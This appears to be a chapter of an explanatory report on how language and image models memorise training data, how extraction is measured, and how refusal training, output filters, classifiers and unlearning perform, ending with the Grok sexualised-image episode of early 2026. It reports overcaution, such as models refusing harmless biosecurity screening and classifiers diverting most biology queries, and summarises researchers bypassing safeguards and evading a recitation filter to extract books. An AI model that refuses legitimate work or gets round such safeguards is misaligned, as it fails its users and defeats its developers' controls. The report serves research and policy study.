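Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, and considers it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a lot of memorised text. Cooper objects to the coverage figure. The Wikipedia test produced false positives with only one attempt per passage, so a five-word match among thousands of outputs is weak evidence of memorisation. Without controls, we can't tell how much of the 85–90% would remain once false positives were removed. Cooper published the criticism because people involved in current or planned lawsuits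 had asked about citing the study.

### Completing text that was removed from the corpus

Liu and colleagues found that a model can complete some passages word for word without having trained on an exact copy, so extraction may not prove that a text was in the training data. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete when given the first half, deleted every exact copy from the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the passages. When they deleted every passage that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the originals, the share fell to about 1%.

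The team then searched the corpus for text resembling the surviving passages. Each search took a lot of computation, so it checked only a few passages, chosen at random. It found near-duplicates of every one, so the models had not composed them independently. The passages that survived the strictest deletion were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

In another experiment, the team fine-tuned models on garbled copies of recent texts. For a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it replaced many tokens at random, differently in each copy. Even a model with 500 million weights learned to produce the original word for word, although no copy contained it. A dishonest developer could therefore teach a model a text while truthfully stating that the text itself is not in the training data.

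Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training text should count as training text, since the model learned from its content. On that definition, completing such a passage is memorisation, and the experiment is not a counterexample. The disagreement is partly about how to define memorisation, because Liu and colleagues also trace the completions to near-duplicates. Their main experiment used continuations of only 25 tokens, half the usual minimum, and a model is more likely to predict a shorter continuation without having memorised it.

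Extraction is good evidence that a text's content was in the corpus in some form, but weaker evidence of where the developer got it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. It could still complete a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were quotations from other sources that appear all over the web, such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Extracting one passage therefore doesn't prove that the developer copied the book, and a book's best-known passages may remain even after a developer deletes it.

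### Books in open-weight models

The same study tested 14 open-weight models to measure how much of 200 books each had memorised. All the books came from Books3, the collection from an unauthorised file-sharing source. The researchers picked half at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

They ran a version of the 50-token test about every 10 characters through each book, and calculated the probability of each continuation. Coverage is the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one continuation whose probability reaches a chosen minimum. These are results for the first *Harry Potter* book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta:

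| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

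All three models had both books in their training data. Each model's name includes its size in billions of weights, so "70B" means 70 billion. At the study's usual minimum probability of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* was about 96%, and the model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%.

Averages hide how much memorisation varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. A company could cite that figure to argue that memorisation is rare, but it would not help much against the copyright owner of *1984*, since copyright cases concern particular works. The variation is also a problem for authors who sue as a group, because proof that a model memorised one book is weak evidence that it memorised another.

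Developers' choices evidently affect how much a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised passages covering 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek's model and 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, both of similar size. The researchers could not establish whether DeepSeek and Alibaba had used Books3. But Meta trained all the Llama models in the study on Books3, and the newer ones generally memorised more than older ones of similar size.

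To check for false positives, the team tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage counted as extracted. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the probability of reproducing any other passage was below one in a quadrillion. The 0.1% minimum for counting a passage as extracted is therefore very cautious, and the coverage figures are probably too low.

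Short prompts also lower the measured rate of memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. For some other books, longer prompts added little. "Hardly memorised" can therefore mean only that a 50-token prompt extracted little of the text.

Each test starts with a fresh piece of the original, so high coverage does not by itself mean that a model will reproduce a whole book. To attempt this with *Harry Potter*, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words, then repeatedly fed the model's own output back to it, adding only chapter headings. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers call this an extreme case.

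### Memorised text that nobody could extract

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later replaced the 0.1% minimum with a separate one for each book. They compared four books in Llama 3.1's training data with recent books by the same authors. After removing quotations of earlier works from each newer book, they used the highest probability of any remaining passage as the minimum for the older one. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the comparison for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

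These thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, but 31.3% of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. A single comparison book cannot guarantee a particular false-positive rate. However, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* was still above the threshold after it was raised 100,000-fold, so the result does not depend on the exact value.

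Much of this text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* was 12.3% word for word and 18.7% near-verbatim. The team therefore proposes calling text "extractable" only if it passes the matched comparison and a user could obtain it with a realistic number of attempts.

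The share of a book in the weights indicates how much of it a developer distributes with an open-weight model. The extractable share is closer to what a user might encounter, though it assumes that the user supplies 50 tokens of the book each time. Extraction can be quick even when a passage has a low probability. If the probability is about 0.1%, a program that searches for the most likely continuations, instead of picking tokens at random, can often find a near-copy of the passage in one run.

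### Four commercial systems

The open-weight tests used models without chat training, and the researchers could see every probability. Commercial systems usually return only text, and their developers add refusal training and filters against verbatim output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025.

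The team gave each system the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the answer was close enough to the original, the team kept asking it to continue. The team then measured how much of the book appeared in the output in the right order, counting only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words, a much stricter minimum than the usual 37.

In response to a plain request, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%, but only after the researchers had bypassed their safeguards. The longest near-verbatim block from Gemini was 9,070 words long.

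These figures come from single runs, with settings the team chose to extract as much text as possible. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted some early runs, and the team adjusted its requests and settings to prevent this. A casual user would probably have obtained less text. The settings also differed between systems, so the percentages cannot be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which limited what the team could extract, but its weights may still contain the rest of the book.

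Most experiments yielded 10% of a book or less, even though the team had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. An average book would presumably yield less. But even a small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text, such as the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced, which was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 produced no qualifying block from that book, but it wrote scenes with the same characters and similar events, which this measure is designed to exclude.

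As a control, the team tested the four systems on a novel published in July 2025, after the developers' training-data cut-off dates. None could continue its opening. They also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3, so a book's presence in a widely copied collection does not mean that a commercial system will reproduce it.

The full *Harry Potter* run cost about $2.44 with Gemini, $8.16 with Grok and $120 with Claude. There are easier ways to pirate a book, so the results matter mainly as evidence of what the models contain and how well their safeguards work. The team told the developers in September 2025, and its procedure still worked on some systems 90 days later. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of models released in 2026. Larger models tend to memorise more text, but newer safeguards may block more of it, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to current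 systems.

### Personal data and images

Extraction can also expose private information, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues note in their study of near-verbatim extraction. In an early example, GPT-2 reproduced a conversation between two real people. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a 2023 study by Nasr and colleagues extracted verbatim strings of training text, up to about 4,000 characters long, from an earlier version of ChatGPT.

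The measurements on books are a poor guide to how often models reproduce personal data. A phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens, but it is much harder to guess than ten words of ordinary prose. A random guess at a ten-digit number has a one in ten billion chance of being right, so even a short match can be strong evidence of memorisation if the prompt did not contain the number. Invented numbers in the same format could serve as controls. Near-verbatim scoring is less suitable for phone numbers, because a number with one wrong digit may belong to somebody else.

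Repetition probably makes models more likely to memorise personal data as well, so details that many sites have copied are at greater risk than those that appear on a single page. As with books, a low average rate of reproduction does not protect a person whose address a model reliably outputs.

Image models also reproduce some of their training data. Liu and colleagues cite two 2023 studies of this in diffusion models, by Somepalli and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues. Researchers have to compare generated pictures with training images and decide how close a copy must be to count. They cannot use the product of token probabilities, because a diffusion model does not build a picture token by token.

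Duplicates, which are common in LAION's datasets, are a likely cause here too. A watermark such as Getty's appears on many different photographs, much as a licence notice appears on many web pages. A model could therefore learn to draw the watermark without memorising any of the photographs.

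## Tests of refusal training, output filters and unlearning

When researchers asked GPT-4.1 to continue *Harry Potter*, it stopped after the first chapter, although its weights may contain the rest. A developer who cannot afford to retrain a model from scratch can train it to refuse requests, filter its outputs, or try to remove specific material it has learned. All three methods let some harmful or copied outputs through, and these failures are easier to measure for abuse than for copyright.

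### What refusal training changes

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes a model on examples of unwanted requests, each followed by a refusal. This makes the opening words of a refusal likelier after similar requests. In simplified form, the probability that a model outputs some unwanted content $c$ in response to a request $x$ is

$$P(c \mid x) = P(\text{comply} \mid x) \times P(c \mid \text{comply}, x)$$

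Refusal training makes a model less likely to comply with the kinds of request it recognises. It has little effect on whether the model succeeds when it does try to comply, which depends on what the model has learned. Suppose a model that tries to recite a certain page succeeds 90% of the time. If refusal training reduces compliance to 0.1%, the page appears in response to about nine of every 10,000 requests. If the model fails to recognise a request and complies 95% of the time, the page appears about 86% of the time.

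In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 405B on the same books. The version without chat training reproduced a lot of text, while the chat version reproduced hardly any. Refusals probably don't fully explain the difference, because chat training involves more than teaching a model to refuse. GPT-4o, for example, generally answered the team's requests with scenes of its own. Later fine-tuning can restore a model's recall of books that its developer had trained it to withhold.

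Models also refuse harmless requests. *BioFirewall*, a 2026 paper on biological security, reports how often several models declined to screen 200 biological sequences. Half of the sequences were stand-ins for toxins and half were harmless. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives these counts for three of the models:

| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
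| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

The two models that refused could partly distinguish the groups. But the task was meant to detect dangerous sequences, so even their refusals of toxin stand-ins hindered safety work. Some refusals may have come from separate filters, which Anthropic also uses.

### What text matching misses

The simplest output filter compares each output with a list of protected texts and blocks long matches. Suppose it blocks any output that shares 40 consecutive words with a protected book. A copy with every 40th word changed has no matching run longer than 39 words, so it passes, although 97.5% of its words are the same.

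Models produce such near-copies even when no one is trying to evade a filter. In Cooper and colleagues' test on *The Great Gatsby*, a filter that blocked only the exact passage would have missed about three-fifths of the exact and near-exact copies.

Blocking shorter matches would catch more copies, but it would also block common phrases and legitimate quotations more often. The filter also needs the protected texts, and a developer with a poorly documented corpus cannot list them all. Matching outputs against the whole corpus requires no list, but it would block Bible verses, software licences and other text that people may freely reproduce.

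### A billion requests a day

A classifier can recognise unwanted content that is not on any list. It gives each request or output a score, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold catches more bad outputs but also blocks more good ones.

Even an accurate classifier makes mostly wrong blocks if bad outputs are rare. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, of which one in 100,000 would lead to a bad output. The filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest:

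| | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |
| Blocked | 9,500 | 999,990 |
| Let through | 500 | 998,990,010 |

So 500 bad outputs reach users every day, and the filter blocks about a million good ones. With $b$ as the share of bad requests, $s$ as the share of them that the filter catches and $f$ as the share of good ones that it wrongly blocks, the share of blocks that are correct is

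$$\frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f} = \frac{9{,}500}{9{,}500 + 999{,}990} \approx 0.94\%$$

If the filter caught 95% of bad requests, it could wrongly block only about one good request in 105,000 for half of its blocks to be correct.

The filter in this example blocks about 105 good outputs for every bad one it catches. That may be acceptable for stopping instructions for a weapon, but not for stopping a mild insult. More than 99% of blocked requests are innocent, so a block is poor evidence against a user, and a developer who automatically banned everyone the filter stopped would mostly ban innocent people.

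When harmful items are rare, most of a model's refusals can be of harmless ones, which a test with equal numbers of each does not show. In the *BioFirewall* test, 61% of Claude Sonnet 5's refusals were of toxin stand-ins. If only one sequence in 1,000 had been a stand-in, and the model had refused stand-ins and other sequences at the same rates as in the test, that share would have been about 0.15%.

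### Published error rates and costs

Anthropic has published figures for the classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on synthetic examples based on a written list of what is and is not allowed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early prototype that refused far too often and an improved version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares that improved version with its 2026 successor. The last two rows below apply their refusal rates to the example of a billion requests, again assuming that the filter catches 95% of bad outputs:

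| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% more than without the classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computation | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Good outputs blocked per day | 3.8 million | 500,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 0.25% | 1.9% |

The assumed 95% matches the 2025 result. The classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. But the test used 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, and real users' attempts may be easier or harder to catch.

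There is no comparable percentage for the 2026 version. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious vulnerability, or about 0.005 per thousand attempts. This rate doesn't measure the share of bad outputs that get through, because many people could exploit the same vulnerability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the research paper on this version, counts attempts only from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This leaves out people who were hardly trying, but a stricter classifier would refuse more queries, which would bring more testers into the count and make the rate look lower.

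The cost figures are estimates too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the figure for the 2025 version by calculating how many tokens the classifiers would process in a sample of 1,000 real exchanges. The 1% for the newer version applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The same filter would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

Most of the saving in computation comes from checking in two stages. The first classifier screens every exchange and needs very little computation, as it reuses calculations the model has already made. It sends only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, which needs more computation and reads the request and the answer together. For example, if the first check adds 0.5% to the computation for an answer, the second adds 40%, and one exchange in 100 needs both, the average increase is 0.9%.

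However, a bad output is blocked only if both stages flag it. If the first flags 97% of bad outputs and the second flags 98% of those it receives, the system blocks about 95%. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on hardware for screening AI traffic, reports that OpenAI also uses small classifiers to decide what a slower one should assess, and sometimes runs the slower one in parallel to avoid delays. Unless the system holds the answer until the check is complete, the user may see it first.

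These low error rates apply to a narrow set of subjects. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers that also covered cybersecurity and most of biology. When these classifiers flagged a request, an older model answered it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05%.

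The interventions were also spread unevenly, which the average does not show. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Outside testers had trouble evaluating the model because it kept passing their questions to the older one. On the ProgramBench benchmark, this happened 100% of the time, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The founder of an AI routing company told Axios that some customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

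In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. The next month, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for users of its coding tool, partly because Anthropic allowed the new model to look for software vulnerabilities, which the old rules prohibited. A drop in interventions can therefore result from a more accurate classifier, a change in the developer's rules, or both.

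### Why infringement is harder to filter

A classifier can often recognise a threat or instructions for making a poison from the output alone, but whether an output infringes copyright depends on facts that are not in the output: the work it copies, the licence and the use.

In the United States, a copyright plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes the Supreme Court's example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Both poems are original because neither poet copied the other. A filter given only one of the poems cannot detect whether its author had read the other.

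The same picture can also be lawful for one user and not for another. Suppose an image model produces a close copy of one of Robert Kneschke's stock photographs. A customer whose licence covers the use may publish it. A newspaper may be able to print it in an article about Kneschke's lawsuit, but an advertiser without a licence probably cannot use it.

Vyas and colleagues point out that generative models, unlike search engines, do not record where their outputs came from. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, concludes that users have no practical, general way to be sure whether an output infringes. Developers, similarly, cannot calculate a filter's error rates without outputs correctly labelled as infringing or not. They can filter for something easier to measure, such as long verbatim matches, but this is not the same as infringement.

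### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues proposed a standard that does not require anyone to judge individual outputs. It compares a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work in question. A model is $k$-near access-free if, for every protected work $C$, prompt $x$ and output $y$,

$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^k \cdot \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

Each increase of 1 in $k$ doubles how much likelier an output may be than under the safe model.

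Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of one in four. Its chance of producing the whole passage is $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. With $k = 20$, the other model can produce the passage at most about a million times as often, or about once in $10^{24}$ attempts. A model that recited the memorised passage half the time would need $k = 99$ to meet the standard. With $k = 20$, a five-token phrase gets no protection because the limit on its probability is above 1, but copyright rarely protects such short phrases.

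Training a separate safe model for every work would take too much compute. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in half and train one model on each half. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. They then combine the two models, making the probability of each output proportional to the lower of the probabilities the two models assign it.

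For example, suppose each half contains a different protected poem. Each model recites its own poem half the time and otherwise writes ordinary text. Both models give the same probabilities to ordinary text. The lower probability for each poem is practically zero, so the combined model almost never recites either. Ordinary text becomes twice as likely as in either original model, so $k = 1$.

Another version of the method works as an output filter for an existing model. If an output is more than $2^k$ times as likely under that model as under at least one of the safe models, the filter discards it and the model generates another. This resembles the matched comparisons that researchers use to detect memorisation. The filter needs no list of protected texts, but the developer has to train the safe models and generate a replacement for every rejected output. Rejections also weaken the guarantee,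 raising the guaranteed $k$ by 1 if the filter discards half of the outputs.

### Which items contain the work

The method fails if both halves of the data contain the same work, because both models can then memorise it. If a developer splits the data at random, a work that appears twice has a 50% chance of ending up in both halves. For a work that appears ten times, the chance is 99.8%. In a demonstration with small pictures, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two images to a dataset, but they knew which items were copies and kept all the copies of each image in the same half.

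If a work appears in at most $m$ items, the developer can split the data into $m + 1$ parts and train a model on each, so that at least one model is trained without the work. Each model then has less data to learn from. This is impractical for a novel quoted on thousands of web pages, because the developer would have to split the data into thousands of parts.

Removing duplicates helps only if the copies look alike. Visitors' photographs of Mickey Mouse at Disney World, such as those in the CommonCanvas training data, may have little in common except the character. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping items by content or by metadata such as authorship, but web datasets often don't record authorship.

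### Objections to the standard

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, argue that someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Comparison with a "safe" model that learned a poem from an unauthorised copy is therefore a poor test of innocence. Other legal scholars and computer scientists object that such standards restrict fair use and the copying of public-domain works, but can miss protected text that appears in many items.

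Vyas and colleagues leave open whether courts would accept their standard. The standard also applies only to outputs, so a model whose weights contained its entire training set could meet it as long as the model never reproduced the protected works. It therefore does not help settle whether the weights themselves are an illegal copy.

Cohen also proves that a near access-free model can reproduce training data word for word. In the proof, each model stores its training texts under short descriptions of their ideas, which copyright does not protect. Given the description of a book, the model trained on the half of the data that contains the book gives it a probability of 1 and every other output zero. The other model gives the book a tiny probability, such as $2^{-100}$. The combined model takes the lower of the two probabilities for each output, which is $2^{-100}$ for the book and zero for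 everything else. It then rescales these values to add up to 1, which gives the book a probability of 1.

This does not contradict the original theorem, which lets $k$ vary with the prompt. Here $k$ is 100, which allows the model to recite the book every time. Using the same small $k$ for all prompts prevents this, but the guarantee still covers only one answer at a time. Cohen constructs another model that meets the standard for any chosen $k$ but reveals a little of its training data in each answer, so a user can eventually reconstruct all of it.

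Both models are artificial, and Cohen accepts that the method may work well in many natural settings. But the proofs show that meeting the standard does not rule out copying. In an experiment, other researchers also produced infringing images despite a version of the protection, though their version differed somewhat from the original.

Cohen's alternative uses differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one item can affect the model. The user's own behaviour also matters. Let $\beta$ be the highest probability that a user would copy a protected work if the model had never had access to it. If the training data gives access to $N$ protected works, and no two items derive from the same one, the probability of copying is at most about

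$$e^{\varepsilon} N \beta$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stricter privacy. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and $N = 200{,}000$, a user who accepts a 10% risk needs a $\beta$ of about three in a billion. (Cohen's paper gives about one in a million for this case, which does not follow from the formula.) Cohen conjectures that careful users can achieve a $\beta$ of between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody can check a given user's $\beta$.

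This method also requires developers to know which items derive from the same work. Cohen considers this feasible, though expensive, for tens of thousands of items, but hopeless for the data needed to pretrain a large model.

### Unlearning and the retrained model

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, the forget set. The usual standard is a model retrained from scratch without that data. In the strictest version, the unlearning procedure $U$ must produce any given set $T$ of possible models about as often as the retraining procedure $R$ does:

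$$P(U \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(R \in T) + \delta$$

The same must hold with $U$ and $R$ swapped. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible, an outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

In October 2026, Alkhatib and colleagues argued that this is the wrong goal, partly because a small change in a model's weights can greatly change its behaviour. They flipped the signs of some weights in five image classifiers, which changed the weights by at most 2% overall. Accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points.

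This is a good argument against judging unlearning by how close the weights are to those of a retrained model, but it is weaker against the formal definition. If two procedures produce nearly the same distribution of models, the distributions of those models' outputs must also be nearly the same. A developer who met the definition could therefore promise that the unlearned model behaves much like a retrained one.

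A retrained model may still produce the unwanted output. Alkhatib and colleagues cite language models that had unlearned the *Harry Potter* books but could still infer much of the story from sources such as Wikipedia. Their pictures from CommonCanvas are weaker evidence, because the characters appeared in that model's training photographs.

They also report an experiment with an image classifier that gives each picture a list of possible labels, designed to include the correct one about 95% of the time. After retraining without the forget set, the classifier's accuracy on those pictures fell from 84% to 33%, but its lists still included the correct label nearly as often as before. They take this as a sign that the classifier had not fully forgotten the pictures. However, an uncertain classifier can include the correct label by giving a longer list, so the result does not show how much information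 about the pictures it retained.

Developers can also fake proof of unlearning. Alkhatib and colleagues cite a theorem that, under certain conditions, a developer can construct a training history that leaves out the disputed data but leads to the same weights. A user who received this history could not tell whether the developer had removed the data.

### Statistical guarantees on outputs

Alkhatib and colleagues want developers to guarantee what a model outputs instead of how closely it resembles a retrained one. For example, a developer might certify that a system reveals a user's private information at most 1% of the time. Their formal definition uses a grading function to divide outputs into admissible and inadmissible ones. It has two conditions:

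$$P_{\text{retain}}(\text{admissible}) \ge 1 - \alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{forget}}(\text{inadmissible}) \ge \beta$$

Here the developer chooses $\beta$ as a target, and it is unrelated to Cohen's $\beta$. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 99\%$, the model must give admissible answers to at least 95% of requests about the material it should retain, and must fail to give admissible answers to at least 99% of requests about the forget set.

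This works if the grade measures how closely an answer matches a reference, such as the text of a book, but not if it measures how harmless the answer is, because the condition for the forget set would then require harmful answers. For abuse, a direct limit on the share of harmful outputs makes more sense.

The developer can meet such a guarantee by changing the weights, training the model to refuse, adding a filter or combining these. Outsiders can check it if they have suitable test requests and can grade the answers. But the guarantee may not satisfy data protection law, which mainly regulates how organisations process personal data rather than what their models output. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend separate work on whether attackers can recover training data from the weights.

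To certify a limit, the developer grades the model's answers to a random sample of requests, called calibration data. In the simplest case, none of the $n$ answers is bad. The developer can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Certifying that at most 1% of answers are bad takes 299 test answers without a bad one, and certifying a limit of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A 1% limit may offer little protection against persistent users. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a bad output, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

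### Users who differ from the calibration data

Guarantees of this kind assume that future requests resemble the calibration data. In image experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, a filtered model produced unsafe pictures for at most 1.5% of 1,000 ordinary prompts, so a developer could have certified a limit of 3%. But the same model's rate for adversarial prompts was 18.3%.

If a fraction $a$ of a deployer's requests is adversarial, the overall rate could be as high as

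$$1.5\% \times (1 - a) + 18.3\% \times a$$

The average rate of unsafe pictures exceeds the 3% limit once about one request in 11 is adversarial, even though the model has not changed. A user who sends only adversarial prompts will get unsafe pictures about 18% of the time, even if the average stays below the limit.

Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that requests may change, especially when people deliberately probe for forgotten material. They consider this manageable with statistical methods designed for such changes, but these methods require an assumption about how large the change will be. For example, if no request becomes more than $w$ times as common as it was in the calibration data, the rate of bad outputs can rise at most $w$-fold. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% while allowing for $w = 10$, a developer must certify 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 answers without a bad one instead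 of 299.

No such $w$ exists for requests that could not have occurred in the calibration data. Attackers will look for such requests, and they can keep changing their prompts after the developer has finished testing. Testing with adversarial prompts helps only against attacks similar to the ones tested.

Deployers can reduce the problem by recalibrating with requests from their own users. A children's homework service and a site for horror artists would need different samples, and each would have to repeat the test as its users changed. A few hundred or a few thousand graded answers may be enough to certify a modest limit for abuse. Graders checking for infringement must first find out which work each answer may have copied, and then what licence and use apply.

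## Reported harms from image generators in public use

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Within two weeks, Grok had published at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures, including some of children. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, develops Grok and owned X at the time.

### What users could do

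In December 2025, xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to a lawsuit by Virginia's attorney general described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok's account and write something like "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the altered picture publicly. In the policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics reports that 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts. Simple requests worked without a jailbreak.

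Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Grok's website, which had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content since August 2025, produced more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts, but did not post it publicly by default.

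### Counting the images

Several journalists and researchers outside X counted the sexualized images Grok produced there. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used one AI model to find images of women and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research organisation, drew a random sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's figures. AI Forensics collected images without selecting for content. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh examined a single day's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

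| Count | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 of about 4.6 million | 65% sexualised, including 0.5% that probably showed children |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images posted that day | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |

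Oh's figure comes to about 160,000 images a day. Scaled up to all of Grok's posts, the Times count gives about 200,000 a day and CCDH's about 270,000. These estimates agree fairly closely, given their different definitions and dates.

CCDH's estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age would widen it. AI Forensics reported that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes fully clothed children, and Google's Gemini model judged the ages (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026).

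CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, whether or not the person had agreed. A picture like the one Musk shared of himself would count. CCDH's estimate of three million is therefore not a count of victims or illegal images.

### What X changed

X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

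The share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits did not apply to the app or the website.

The Scottish magazine Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. Engadget reported in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that images from deleted posts remained accessible at their direct web addresses.

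### What regulators have done

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 12 January, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation the same day. California's attorney general began another and, on 16 January, demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of such images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). CyberScoop also lists formal investigations in the European Union, South Korea, Canada and Brazil.

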